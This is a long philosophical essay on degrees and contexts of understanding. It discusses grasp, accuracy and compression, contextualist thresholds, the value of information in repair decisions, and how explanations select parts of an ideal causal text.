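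By contrast, a scientist who is more strongly committed to her model does not understand the climate any better for it. She must be disposed to use the model when a question about the climate comes up, but she need not believe it, since she knows that parts of it are false. She may also accept it for some purposes only. For example, she might use it to project the global mean temperature in 2100 but not rainfall around the Mediterranean.

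Baumberger defends the condition with the example of an imaginary scientist, Richard, who works out exactly why the space shuttle Challenger exploded. A cover-up then leads him to doubt his model, and he gives explanations based on it a probability of only about 30%. Baumberger says that the explosion is understandable in terms of Richard's model, but that Richard no longer understands it. I think this is right, because Richard could pass an examination on the model but would not give the correct answer if asked why the shuttle exploded.

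### What someone with a good grasp can do

Alison Hills has given the best-known list of the abilities that make up grasp, for understanding-why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her term for them, "cognitive control". Take a loaf of bread that has failed to rise because the baker used scalding water, which killed the yeast. Someone who understands why it failed can

1. follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
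2. give it in her own words;
3. conclude, from the information that the water was scalding, that the loaf will probably not rise;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar but changed case, for instance that dough made with ice-cold water will rise slowly;
5. work back from the flat loaf to the hot water as the explanation;
6. work back in the same way in a changed case, and suggest cold water as the reason why some other dough is slow.

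A child who has been told "the water was too hot" can probably manage the third of these. But if she has learned only that heat is bad for bread, she may expect ice-cold water to make the best loaf. She gets the changed case wrong because she does not know that yeast is alive and that cold slows it down without killing it.

People can also have one of these abilities without another. Many, for example, can follow an explanation they could never have put together. Baumberger therefore treats following and restating an explanation as a minimal grasp, and being able to apply the theory oneself as a good one. Working back from the flat loaf to the water is harder than it looks, because old yeast, or no yeast, also makes flat bread. To do it reliably, a baker has to know the other possible causes and how to tell them apart.

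The changed cases also suggest a rough way to compare two people's understanding, by how far a case can differ from the familiar ones before each person goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mechanics who understand engines can make sense of engines they have never seen. An apprentice may do as well as these mechanics on the one model he trained on but be unable to make sense of any other.

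Hubert and Malfatti argue that grasp is not a reasonable condition for ideal understanding. They instead require accuracy, intelligibility, sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. But intelligibility probably overlaps with grasp.

### Ptolemy and Copernicus

Wilkenfeld (2015) argues in *MUDdy understanding* that understanding can be better or worse in two dimensions, representational accuracy and intelligibility. Representational accuracy is how similar the world is to the way a person represents it. He uses intelligibility to cover whatever a person's understanding enables her to do or infer. How much each counts depends on the context. Intelligibility matters most for building a bridge, although a bridge-builder would understand bridges better if she had a more accurate picture of the basic physics. Accuracy matters more for writing a textbook of theoretical physics.

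Wilkenfeld was arguing mainly against Henk de Regt, who had come to think that only intelligibility counts. De Regt's reason was that scientists seem to gain understanding from theories and models that are plainly false. Wilkenfeld replied with a case from the history of astronomy.

From the Earth, Mars usually appears to drift in one direction against the stars, but every couple of years it turns back for a while. Ptolemaic astronomers explained this by having Mars move on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth on a larger one. Copernicus's explanation was that the Earth also goes around the sun, and overtakes Mars. Wilkenfeld says that Copernicus's system at first made less accurate predictions than the Ptolemaic system. People in the sixteenth century could do little with a theory of the planets except make predictions. So if only intelligibility counts, a Ptolemaic astronomer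 had a better understanding of why Mars turns back than a Copernican who had correctly put the sun at the centre, which Wilkenfeld finds hard to believe.

De Regt could say that the Copernican system was simpler and therefore easier to use. Wilkenfeld answers that ease of use comes mostly from familiarity, and that astronomers trained on Ptolemy had no trouble with his system. Besides, deriving false predictions easily is no advantage. If it were, the best theory would be one from which everything follows.

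De Regt and Victor Gijsbers have since accepted the conclusion that Wilkenfeld finds implausible. Baumberger, who reports this, thinks the real sixteenth century is a poor test case because each astronomer was ahead in some respect. He asks us to imagine a moment when both theories were equally intelligible and predicted equally well. He says the Copernican would clearly have understood the planets better then, and that only accuracy can explain the difference.

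This is a better test, but it depends on what counts as using a theory. Suppose someone asks how Mars would appear to move if the Earth stood still. The Copernican can answer that Mars would no longer appear to turn back. The Ptolemaic astronomer thinks the Earth does stand still, so he expects no change. If intelligibility includes getting questions like this right, the two theories were never equally intelligible, and de Regt can agree that the Copernican understood better. Søndergaard defends a similar view, on which accuracy reduces to usability for the purposes of understanding, mainly because this makes for a simpler theory.

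Cases in which accuracy and usability really separate are harder to find than they seem, at least if using a theory includes working out what would have happened had things been different. Wilkenfeld has a stranger case that might seem to be an exception. In some possible world, people predict the future from the livers of dead animals. Their detailed theory has its own laws and, by sheer chance, is always right about where Venus will appear in the night sky. It is as useful for prediction as anyone could wish, yet it seems a poor basis for understanding Venus. Wilkenfeld admits that our intuitions may be unreliable in so improbable a world. But the liver-readers would also go wrong if asked where Venus would have been had a particular liver been larger, since it would have been in the same place.

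Wilkenfeld and de Regt disagree less about the actual history than their dispute suggests. By Wilkenfeld's own standards, the Ptolemaic astronomer may have had the better understanding in any context where prediction was what mattered, such as drawing up an almanac. But Wilkenfeld can add that the Copernican had the better understanding in another respect, which de Regt cannot do if use is understood narrowly.

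### Understanding as compression

If accuracy and ability both matter, a single measure may combine them, and Wilkenfeld proposes one in *Understanding as Compression*. He teaches logic, and he suspects that after a night's cramming his students could recite more facts about it than he can. They may have memorised a proof of twenty or thirty steps that he has never learned by heart, but he can reconstruct it whenever he needs it from some basic facts, rules and strategies he remembers. When he was a student himself, a classmate memorised an entire proof for an examination and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

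On this view, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate core. The context determines what kind of information is useful. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant, since otherwise she could produce endless facts without finding the right one.

Wilkenfeld takes his measure of size from a theory of learning called minimum description length. Someone who has to remember a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can store all of them, or she can store the rule "alternate, starting with 0". In general, a hypothesis H compresses some data D if

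L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of what we still have to write down about the data once we have the hypothesis, and L(D) is the length of a plain list. For the digits, the rule is very short and nothing is left over. For a million coin tosses, no rule is likely to save anything.

Wilkenfeld rejects the possible objection that understanding is just useful knowledge and that compression adds nothing. The reply is that a person who can get one new result out of a theory is not on a par with a person who can get whole new proofs out of it. If we care how much someone can produce from how little, we already care about compression.

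Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the same measure for an account meant to apply to both people and machine-learning systems. His scale runs from a system that has only memorised its data to one that predicts well under a wide range of conditions and whose internal model compactly captures how the parts of its subject depend on one another. He illustrates the scale with the planets. Tycho Brahe had excellent tables of positions and could predict where a planet would be a short time ahead. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses and three laws. Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gauss then showed why the force might weaken this way, since anything that spreads out evenly from a point in three dimensions does.

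Compression accounts very well for the step from Brahe to Kepler, because a few laws replace long tables. It accounts less well for the step from Newton to Gauss, because "the square of the distance" is already so short that deriving it saves almost no space, yet the derivation seems to improve our understanding a good deal. Arguably it does save space once we include light, electric charge and everything else that follows the same pattern, but this shortens our description of physics as a whole and hardly shortens our description of the planets.

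Freeborn says that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A program that sorts photographs may learn to go by the background, because the objects it is meant to identify happened to appear against similar backgrounds in its training data. This compresses the data, but it is the wrong pattern, and the program will fail when the backgrounds change. Freeborn therefore also requires that a system's predictions stay about the same when we vary things that ought to make no difference. A system understands better when its predictions hold steady under more of these changes.

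Compression also fails to distinguish describing data briefly from describing what produced them. Wilkenfeld considers 22 points that come from a simple curve with some random error. A much more complicated curve can pass close to all of them, and storing it may take less space than storing the simple curve plus 22 separate errors. He accepts that the complicated curve provides more understanding for someone who wants to understand only these points. This seems wrong to me, and he admits that it is counterintuitive. He defends it by arguing that the simple curve does better as soon as we also care about future points.

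Causes raise a related problem. The rule "when the barometer falls, a storm is coming" compresses a long record of the weather, but it does not explain any storm. Wilkenfeld can reply that we usually want information about causes, and that the rule generates none. That is fair, but the reply relies on his clause about useful information rather than on compression. Some causal explanations also contain very little to unpack. His six-year-old daughter understands why he was late when he says that a meeting ran long. He allows that she has some understanding, and says that his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, has more.

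Finally, compression does not measure justification. Two people could hold the same short theory and derive the same things from it, although only one has any good reason to accept it. Their understanding differs in degree on Baumberger's account but not on Wilkenfeld's. Readers who doubt that justification is a separate dimension may see this as a point in favour of compression. Wilkenfeld's definition still requires accuracy separately, however, so he has not reduced every dimension to one measure.

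### When neither person is simply ahead

Because understanding has several dimensions, one person can be ahead of another in one and behind in another. Suppose we could score two people from 0 to 1 on each of Baumberger's three dimensions and add up each person's weighted scores. In a classroom, grasping a simple model well often matters more than matching the real climate closely, so we might give grasp a weight of 0.6 and the other two dimensions 0.2 each. For projecting the climate of a particular region, we might give the 0.6 to accuracy instead.

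| | Grasp | Accuracy | Justification | Total, classroom | Total, regional projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

A's total for the classroom is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The order reverses for the regional projection, although neither person has changed. With these scores, A ranks above B whenever grasp has more weight than accuracy, and below B whenever it has less. A third person with 0.9 for both grasp and accuracy and 0.5 for justification would score higher than both in either setting. As under Kelp's rule, we can rank some people without weights, but not A and B.

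Without a purpose, there may be no fact about whether A or B understands the climate better. It would still be a mistake to conclude that they understand it equally well. If they did, even a slight improvement in A's grasp, from 0.9 to 0.91, would make A the better of the two, but someone who could not choose between them before the improvement would probably still be unable to choose after it.

These numbers are invented, and Baumberger doubts that any such procedure could mechanically measure how good someone's understanding is. The conditions contain terms open to interpretation, there is no set method for judging how well a person meets them, and usually nobody can state exact weights that hold across contexts. He thinks we have to rely on informal judgment, as scientists do when they choose between theories. Adding up scores also assumes that a high score in one dimension can always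 make up for a low score in another. A historian with a perfect grasp of phlogiston theory would get 0.6 in the classroom for that alone, even if she scored zero for accuracy.

A reviewer of his paper objected that if the definition doesn't say how to weigh the three dimensions, it gives no answer in the many cases where each of two people is ahead in a different dimension. But we may often have a clear view about who understands better in such cases. If so, it is uncertain whether the new concept is close enough to the ordinary one to serve as an explication of it.

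Baumberger agrees that he needs to say more about weighing. In the meantime, he suggests that we can find the weights for a given context from our intuitive judgments about who understands better. This looks circular because he also uses such judgments to test the definition, a worry he compares to calibrating and testing a model on the same data. He answers that we can split the judgments, as modellers split their data. Some can set the weights, and others, such as judgments about people who differ in only one dimension, can test the result.

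The reply deals with the circularity, but the test cases he mentions are too easy. If two people differ only in grasp, the one with the better grasp ranks higher whatever the weights are, as long as grasp has some weight. Cases like his pairs of climate scientists can therefore support the claim that a dimension matters, but they can't show whether we have weighed it correctly. To check the weights, we would need further judgments about people like A and B in the same context, and enough agreement on those judgments for them to count as data.

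## How much understanding is enough for a purpose

Khalifa admits that his understanding of why his car moves amounts to little more than being able to press the gas pedal. This has been enough for driving in Vermont, but not in a repair shop, where he relies on his mechanic. He concludes that he understands why his car moves by the standards of the road but not by those of the shop, although he knows the same things about the car in both places.

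The sentence "she understands it" is true only if her understanding reaches a certain degree, called the threshold. Khalifa thinks the threshold depends on the context, roughly the conversation in which someone says the sentence and what the speakers are trying to do. This view is called contextualism about understanding, and Kelp, Baumberger and Wilkenfeld also hold versions of it. They disagree about what a person needs to pass the threshold and how a context sets it.

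### Three conditions for "she understands"

According to Khalifa, "S understands why p" is true in a context if and only if S has minimal understanding of why p and comes close enough, for that context, to ideal understanding, the best that is logically possible. The minimum rules out people who believe no correct explanation, who could otherwise count as understanding in a sufficiently undemanding conversation. The comparison with the ideal is needed because some conversations, such as those in the repair shop, demand more than the minimum.

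Kelp also measures understanding by how close it comes to the maximum, but he adds that tasks determine how close a person must come. On his account, "S understands P" is true in a context if and only if S's knowledge of P is close enough to complete and well-connected knowledge that she would be sufficiently likely to succeed at any task concerning P that the context sets. He assumes that she has whatever other skills the task needs and uses them in favourable conditions.

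Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) defines understanding without reference to an ideal. On this account, a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways, so that the modified version would let her make useful inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. Typical modifications are correcting a small mistake and applying the representation to a new case.

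| | What the person must have | What the context settles |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa | Minimal understanding, and closeness to the ideal | How close is close enough |
| Kelp | Enough connected knowledge to succeed at certain tasks, given the other skills they need | Which tasks |
| Wilkenfeld | A mental representation that she can adapt to good effect | Which situations she must be able to adapt it to, and what counts as a good effect |

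Kelp's condition is more informative than Khalifa's. A garage owner deciding how well a new employee has to understand engines can use a list of the repairs that come in every week, but gets no help from "closely enough to the ideal". But Khalifa could also use such tasks to set the standard, since nothing in his definition excludes them.

Wilkenfeld's condition is the only one of the three that a made-up story might meet. Kelp imagines a woman who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can extend the story and repair small errors in it. Kelp says that she meets Wilkenfeld's condition, but that the story has not improved her understanding of how elephants evolved, even if by some incredible chance it is true. If she were a professor of biology, nobody would accept the story in her lectures as an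 alternative to the standard theory. Wilkenfeld could answer that a false story leads to false conclusions about elephants, which are not useful, but he would still have to say something about luck to deal with the case where the story happens to be true.

### The pupil, the professor and the dyslexic student

One of Wilkenfeld's examples, which Kelp also uses, is about understanding the geography of Scotland. Primary school teachers discussing a recent exam may truly say that a pupil understands Scotland's geography, but a committee hiring a professor of geography could not truly say so. All three conditions can explain this difference. In Kelp's terms, the teachers' tasks might include finding Glasgow on a map, while the committee's include supervising research. Khalifa's condition covers only understanding why, so we have to pick a question, such as why the west of Scotland gets more rain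 than the east. The answer "The wind brings it in from the Atlantic" is close enough to the ideal for a primary school but not for a university.

Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, quotes a similar case of Wilkenfeld's about a girl who scored 4 out of 5 in Advanced Placement calculus, a university-level exam that American pupils take at school. She clearly understands calculus for the purpose of a summer internship and clearly doesn't for a professorship, but it is unclear whether she does for admission as a student to an elite mathematics department. Kelp's tasks would not settle the unclear case, because "sufficiently likely to succeed" is itself vague.

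A small child may meet Kelp's condition for understanding but not Khalifa's. Kelp suggests that for us to say a small child understands something, it may be enough that she could answer some fairly easy multiple-choice questions. A four-year-old who says that her ice cream melted because it was hot can probably meet Khalifa's minimum too. A child who can point to every Scottish island on a map, but can't explain anything about any of them, does not meet it. Her teacher might still say that she has understood the map of Scotland quite well for her age, which fits Kelp's condition better.

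If the threshold for understanding were actual success at certain tasks, some students who understand the material would count as not understanding it. Wilkenfeld points out that American universities make special arrangements for dyslexic students because these students cannot always do what we expect of someone who understands the material. He thinks it would be foolhardy to assume that there is always some other task in which such a student could show her understanding.

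None of the three conditions has this consequence. Khalifa's doesn't mention performance, and Wilkenfeld's requires only mental manipulations. Kelp's avoids the consequence through a clause about skills. The dyslexic student understands because she knows enough to pass the exam if she could read and write fluently. Kelp's passive omniscient being understands everything by the same clause, though it cannot perform any task.

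However, the clause may be too generous. Suppose a man knows a hundred separate facts about the tides but cannot reason from any of them. If he could draw inferences, he could answer every question, so by this clause he seems to understand the tides already. Kelp gives a partial answer in a footnote, where he says we can require that the man's knowledge stay the same, in degree and in kind, when we imagine him with additional skills. His facts would then have to remain unconnected. But a person who used a new skill at reasoning would connect them, so it is hard to imagine him with the skill and without the connections. Kelp therefore needs to distinguish skills that only help someone show understanding, such as handwriting, from skills that are part of understanding itself. Dyslexia is an easy case, but a physics student's fluency in algebra is much harder to classify.

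### Memorised answers

Suppose someone has memorised a correct answer for every task he is likely to face. If passing the threshold means succeeding at those tasks, he passes, even though he may understand nothing.

In *The Epistemology of Understanding*, Bachmann describes a woman who has an urgent problem and cares only about solving it. A man gives her a solution that works, but he is only repeating what he heard from somebody else. She may at first say that he understands the problem, but Bachmann thinks she would admit she was wrong as soon as she learned where the solution came from. Bachmann does require a person who understands to be able to solve all the problems that the speaker considers relevant. But whatever the speaker cares about, the person must also know some facts about the matter and some of the relations of dependence between them.

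This is not quite enough, because a reciter can memorize a sentence that states a dependence, such as "The tides depend on the moon's gravity". Wilkenfeld's condition works better here, because the reciter has nothing he could adapt to a slightly different problem. Kelp can say that the reciter's knowledge is as unconnected as that of the man who learned about the litmus paper in four languages.

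Kelp can also reply that people usually overlook part of the task. A teacher who asks why the sky is blue is using that question as a sample, to find out how the pupil would do with others as well. A pupil who would fail almost any other question has not succeeded at what the teacher is testing. This reply works well for examinations, but the woman with the urgent problem doesn't care how the man would do with other questions. She needs an answer from him, not understanding. A correct answer is enough for many purposes, but giving one doesn't prove that a person understands.

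A similar doubt applies to the driver, who perhaps knows how to make the car move without understanding why it moves. Being able to press a pedal seems closer to understanding how to play the trumpet, a kind of understanding Khalifa sets aside, than to understanding why something happens.

Khalifa can answer that the driver also believes that the car moves because he is pressing the pedal. This belief is true, and pressing the pedal makes a difference, since the car would not have moved otherwise. By Khalifa's definition, the driver therefore has minimal understanding. But then his understanding depends on the belief, not on the skill with the pedal that Khalifa mentions, so a racing driver and a nervous learner who share the belief understand equally well why the car moves. Even with the belief, it would be odd to say that an ordinary motorist understands why his car moves when we mean that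 he can drive it. Khalifa's example is more convincing in the repair shop, where few people would say that the driver understands the car, whatever they would say about him on the road.

### When the purpose changes which abilities count

In Khalifa's definition, the context sets how high on a fixed scale someone must be to count as understanding something. Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, argues that the context also selects what we measure. In one conversation we may ask only whether someone's judgments are accurate, and in another whether they are also coherent.

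In Søndergaard's example, your computer breaks down, and you call Ned, a technician, rather than Ted, who develops software, because Ned understands computers better. The next day your company wants to build an app, and you recommend Ted, saying that nobody understands computers better.

Changing only the pass mark between contexts cannot explain this. Suppose each man has a fixed score, P(Ted) and P(Ned). If Ted passes and Ned fails when the topic is the app, then P(Ted) > P(Ned). If Ned passes and Ted fails when the topic is the repair, then P(Ned) > P(Ted), which contradicts the first inequality.

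One could object that the topic has changed, because Ted understands software, Ned understands hardware, and "computers" is just a loose word for either. Morales Carbonell himself warns against hidden changes of topic. In his example, Agatha accepts an argument for the existence of mathematical objects without noticing that it fails to support its conclusion. People may disagree about whether she understood the argument because some are thinking of the whole argument and others of features that she did understand.

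But the order can also reverse within a single topic. In the earlier example, A grasps a climate model better and B has the more accurate one. The pass mark is 0.7 in both settings, and only the weights differ. A passes for the classroom with 0.74 but falls short for regional projections with 0.58, while B passes only for regional projections. Baumberger allows a context to set either a separate threshold for each of his conditions or a combined one for grasp, accuracy and justification. With separate thresholds of 0.6 for grasp and accuracy, neither A nor B would pass in either setting.

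Someone who wants to keep a single list of measures for all contexts can therefore say that the context changes the measures' weights, and that a measure which doesn't matter gets a weight of zero. Morales Carbonell objects that the list would have to be complete in advance, although people keep finding new ways to inquire into things. He also objects that it would be wasteful to evaluate every measure each time somebody says "she understands", when most of them are irrelevant. The first objection is better, because how much work it takes to evaluate a sentence seems to have little to do with whether the sentence is true. Morales Carbonell also grants that if the single evaluation takes the context into account and filters out what is irrelevant, it is equivalent in practice to his own proposal.

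He counts Kelp among those who keep the scale fixed, on the grounds that Kelp uses tasks only to set the bar. He concedes in a note that Kelp's view would become one of his own kind if a context could restrict the range of tasks. Arguably it already is one, since repairing a computer requires some parts of the full truth about computers and writing an app requires others. Two people may be about equally far from knowing everything, though only one of them knows what the job requires. In that case Kelp's phrase "closely enough" is slightly misleading, because it matters which knowledge a person has as well as how much.

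Not every purpose can set the standard. Søndergaard discusses de Regt and Gijsbers's example of the mid-twentieth-century Soviet Union, where applying Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity brought far more social success than applying Darwin's theory of natural selection, because the state imprisoned and even killed Darwinian geneticists. It would be perverse to conclude that Lysenko's theory gave people there a better understanding of heredity. De Regt and Gijsbers therefore admit only scientific goals. Søndergaard finds this too narrow, because he understands the local metro even though he only wants to visit his mother across town. Kelp's definition contains a simpler restriction, that the tasks must concern the thing understood. For heredity, this allows breeding a hardier wheat but excludes staying out of prison.

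### Whose standard counts

Bachmann complains that Kelp and Baumberger never say whose context they mean. At least three people may be involved: one who has a problem, one who might solve it, and one who judges whether the second person understands. Sometimes one person has two or all three of these roles. Bachmann holds that the judge's context counts.

In his main test case, a man judges his own understanding twice in one day. Martin is walking on a North Sea beach with his daughter Paula, who has learned at school that the sea comes and goes. She asks him whether he understands why. He says yes, and that he can tell her all about the tides. He explains that the moon's gravity pulls the water into two bulges, one on the near side of the earth and one on the far side, and that the earth's rotation makes them travel. He adds that the bulges are greatest on coasts open to an ocean, so the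 tides are easier to see at the North Sea than at the Baltic. Paula is satisfied.

In the evening Martin tells his friend Hank, a physicist, about this. Hank points out that the sun also affects the tides and that without it there would be no spring or neap tides. He thinks the difference between the two seas is better explained by how much water each contains. He adds that tidal forces also act on the land and slow the earth's rotation very slightly. Martin knew none of this, and says gloomily that he doesn't understand the tides after all.

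Bachmann thinks both of Martin's statements are true. On the beach, Martin could solve any problem that Paula was likely to raise, but he could not have answered Hank's questions in the pub. He knew exactly the same things when he walked into the pub as he had on the beach.

Someone who thinks the standard for understanding is the same in every context can explain Martin's case in two other ways. If the standard is low, Martin still understands the tides when he is in the pub, but he avoids saying so because a physicist would take it to mean that Martin could keep up with him. Morales Carbonell describes a similar strategy, on which context affects whether we can properly assert a sentence but not whether it is true. If the standard is high, Martin never understood the tides, and on the beach he was speaking loosely, like someone who says it is three o'clock at two minutes to three.

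The low standard explains why Martin would not boast in front of Hank. But he could have said nothing, or "I understand them, just not as well as you do". Instead he says that he doesn't understand them, which is false on this view, so we have to treat his denial as loose talk too, or as an exaggeration. People do talk this way, as when they say "I know nothing about wine" but know a little. The high standard has a larger problem. There is always someone who knows more than Hank, and if the standard lies above ordinary physicists, almost everything people say about understanding is loose talk.

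Bachmann's version also has a difficulty. The words "after all" suggest that Martin now takes back what he said on the beach, but Bachmann needs him to regard both statements as correct. Morales Carbonell prefers a view on which whether "he understands" is true can also depend on the context of the person who assesses it later. This would fit a retraction better, because Martin could judge his earlier claim by the standards of the pub. It would also allow disagreements in which nobody is mistaken, such as when two critics in the same conversation legitimately judge someone's understanding of a painting by different standards. Morales Carbonell does not think this can happen in science, where people who take on the same task have to be able to agree on a solution.

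The dispute about loose talk is about the word "understands" and has few other consequences. Everyone can agree that Martin knew enough for Paula and too little for Hank, and that Hank understands the tides better. Baumberger makes the same point about the whole field, saying that once we accept that understanding has degrees, it is less urgent to decide whether someone with a certain degree of it "really" understands.

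### When conditions change

A person can get by for years on very little understanding, until conditions change. A cook by the sea knows that an egg is done after eight minutes in boiling water. If she moves to La Paz in Bolivia, some 3,600 metres up, her eggs come out underdone because water boils there at about 88°C. Her rule always depended on air pressure, but she didn't need to know that at home, where the pressure hardly varied. A cook who knows that heat sets the egg, and that water boils at a lower temperature where the air is thinner, can work out that she has to boil it for longer.

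Pressing the accelerator pedal moves a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the engine is running, the car is in gear, and the tyres grip the road. On an ordinary day all of this is true, so "press the pedal and it goes" serves the driver as well as everything a mechanic knows. When one of the conditions fails, the rule gives the wrong prediction and doesn't help the driver find the fault. The mechanic knows how the parts between the pedal and the wheels work, so she can still predict what will happen when one of them is broken. Her explanation has more explanatory depth, which means that it stays correct under a wider range of changed conditions.

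Routine success is evidence that someone understands enough for the conditions she has met so far, but only weak evidence that she understands enough for others. Kelp's condition reflects this, because a person's chance of success depends on where she is. A motorist who never drives more than a few streets from a garage may understand her car well enough. That understanding is no longer enough if she plans to cross a desert alone, even though she will spend most of the journey doing exactly what she does in town. It was enough at home partly because people at the nearby garage understood cars better than she did.

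Wilkenfeld's condition requires some of this flexibility, since a representation that a person cannot adapt to any new case does not count as understanding. But the person only has to be able to make small modifications. How large a change someone should be prepared for is a practical question that depends on how likely the change is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how hard it would be to learn more.

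### Whether more explanation is worth its price

Decision theory has a tool for such questions, the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, before making a choice, a rational person can expect to do at least as well by first looking at free evidence as by ignoring it. Let *a* range over the options, let *e* range over the possible findings, and let EU stand for expected utility, the average value of an option weighted by the probabilities. Then

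Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ EU(*a*).

On the left, the person learns *e* and then picks the best option given it, while on the right she picks without learning it. The left side cannot be smaller, because after learning *e* she can still choose what she would have chosen anyway. It is larger only if some possible finding would lead her to a better choice. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information, and the information is worth having if it costs less than that.

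Good was writing about evidence, but we can apply the idea to explanations. Suppose a car won't start. The battery is at fault with probability 0.7, and replacing it costs 100. The alternator (the part that recharges the battery) is at fault with probability 0.3, and replacing it costs 300. A garage charges 50 to find out for certain which it is.

Without a diagnosis, the owner should replace the battery first. She pays 100 in any case, and another 300 if the car still won't start, so on average she pays 100 + 0.3 × 300 = 190. (Starting with the alternator would cost 300 + 0.7 × 100 = 370.) With a diagnosis, she pays only for the broken part, which on average costs 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 300 = 160. The diagnosis saves her 30 on average but costs 50, so she should not buy it.

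Now suppose she is far from home, and a wrong first repair also means a tow for 200. Replacing the battery first now costs 190 + 0.3 × 200 = 250 on average. With a perfect diagnosis she still pays 160, so the diagnosis is worth 90 and she should buy it. She understands the car as well as before, and the probabilities are the same, but an explanation she could do without at home is now worth almost twice its price because a mistake is more expensive. The diagnosis is worth buying if the tow costs more than about 67.

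The garage's test may also be imperfect. The table below gives the average repair bill, excluding the price of the test, for tests that are right 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, whichever part is broken.

| | No tow | Tow of 200 after a wrong first repair |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 190 | 250 |
| 80% reliable | 190 | 248 |
| 90% reliable | 184 | 204 |
| 100% reliable | 160 | 160 |

Without the tow, the 80% test is worth nothing because its result wouldn't change what the owner does. If it points to the alternator, the probability that the alternator is broken rises from 30% to about 63%, but the battery is so much cheaper that she should still try it first. Even with the tow, a 90% test saves only 46, so it is not quite worth 50.

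The 50 buys a single fact about one car. The owner can act on the word "alternator" without knowing what an alternator does, just as the woman with the urgent problem could act on the reciter's solution. To put a value on understanding how cars work, we would have to add up its benefits across all the choices it would improve. If it saved 90 at each breakdown, a course costing 900 would pay for itself after ten. A mechanic may see ten breakdowns in a week, while many drivers won't have ten in their lives. This is a large part of why the mechanic needs to understand more than the driver, even though both want the car to start.

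The test also presupposes some understanding. Someone who has never heard of an alternator cannot give it a probability of 0.3, so they cannot work out whether learning more would be worth the money. Good's proof applies to people who draw the right conclusions from what they learn. A driver who misreads a long technical explanation may choose worse than one who was given none.

Finally, people want to understand many things that they will never have to make a choice about. Søndergaard counts such intellectual interests among those that can determine whether someone understands. His example is an account of what understanding is, which will not feed him or mend a broken chair but may help with other questions in philosophy. We could assign a value to Paula's curiosity about the tides and include it in the calculation, but it would only be a measure of how much she wanted to know. Otherwise,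 nothing she was going to do on the beach depended on the answer, so by this test her father's explanation was not worth the few minutes it took.

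## Explanations that leave things out or say false things

On the beach, Martin told Paula about the moon's pull but not the sun's, and the omission did her no harm. Almost every explanation that is good enough for a purpose leaves something out. Many also contain false statements, such as a physicist's assumption that gas molecules have no size. Leaving out a true detail can even improve an explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether adding a false one ever does.

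### Levels and degrees

How fully someone has explained a thing is different from the level at which she has explained it, though people often assume that an explanation in terms of molecules explains more than one in terms of behaviour. Suppose a driver who has taken an allergy tablet goes through a red light. We can say that he was drowsy, that the parts of his brain that keep people awake were less active than usual, or that the drug was blocking histamine receptors there. These explanations are at the levels of behaviour, an organ and molecules, and each can be sketchy or thorough. A psychologist who has measured how much the tablets slow drivers' reactions has explained more at the level of behaviour than someone who only says "histamine receptors" has explained at the level of molecules.

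The vision researcher David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding anything that processes information requires answers at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register. The table extends this example with a slight and a fuller answer at each level.

| Level | Slight answer | Fuller answer |
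|---|---|---|
| Computation | It adds up prices. | It adds because the bill should not depend on the order of the goods, and because someone who buys an item and returns it should owe nothing. |
| Representation and algorithm | It adds digit by digit. | It uses decimal numbers, starts with the rightmost digits, and carries a one when a column comes to ten or more. |
| Implementation | Metal wheels turn. | Each wheel has ten positions and pushes the next wheel on by one as it passes nine. |

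Each row of this table covers a different question, and the answers become more complete from left to right. A mechanic may know everything in the bottom row and never have wondered why shops add prices instead of multiplying them. More facts about the wheels will not tell him why, since the same wheels could count visitors to a museum. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

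Sometimes the lower level of explanation is the right one, because the question is about a fault in the parts. If the register's total is ten pence too low, the reason may be a worn tooth on a wheel, and then nobody can explain the error without looking at the wheels.

### The part of the story that someone asks for

Even at a single level, nobody gives the whole explanation. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), Peter Railton imagined an ideal explanatory text for each event. It would contain all the event's causes, the causes of those causes, the laws that connect them and the mechanisms at work, in complete detail. Railton thought that scientists want to be able to fill in any part of such a text when they need it, rather than to write the whole text. For him, a person explains an event to the extent that she gives information about its ideal text. "A tyre blew out" gives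 a little of the text for a car accident, and an investigator's report gives much more. Even "the driver had not been drinking" helps, because it rules out some possible texts.

This allows the everyday explanations that failed Hempel and Oppenheim's test, since the blowout is in the text. But the text also includes the oxygen the driver was breathing, which would be a poor answer to give an insurance company.

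Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) helps explain why. He argued that someone who asks why something happened is asking why it happened rather than certain alternatives, which he called the contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back. Each question calls for a different part of the text.

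In another of his examples, a town's mayor has paresis, a late result of syphilis that only a minority of untreated patients develop. If we ask why the mayor has it when most people in the town do not, a good answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose the other members of his country club also had untreated syphilis. If we ask why he has paresis and they don't, the same statement is true but doesn't answer the question, because it doesn't distinguish him from them.

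Van Fraassen also held that context determines what kind of reason is relevant. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to know that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without some limit on relevance, an astrologer could count the positions of the planets as relevant to a president's death and use them to explain it. Combining the two views avoids this problem. The questioner's interests select a part of the ideal text but don't change what it contains, and the text leaves out the planets because they are not among the causes of the death.

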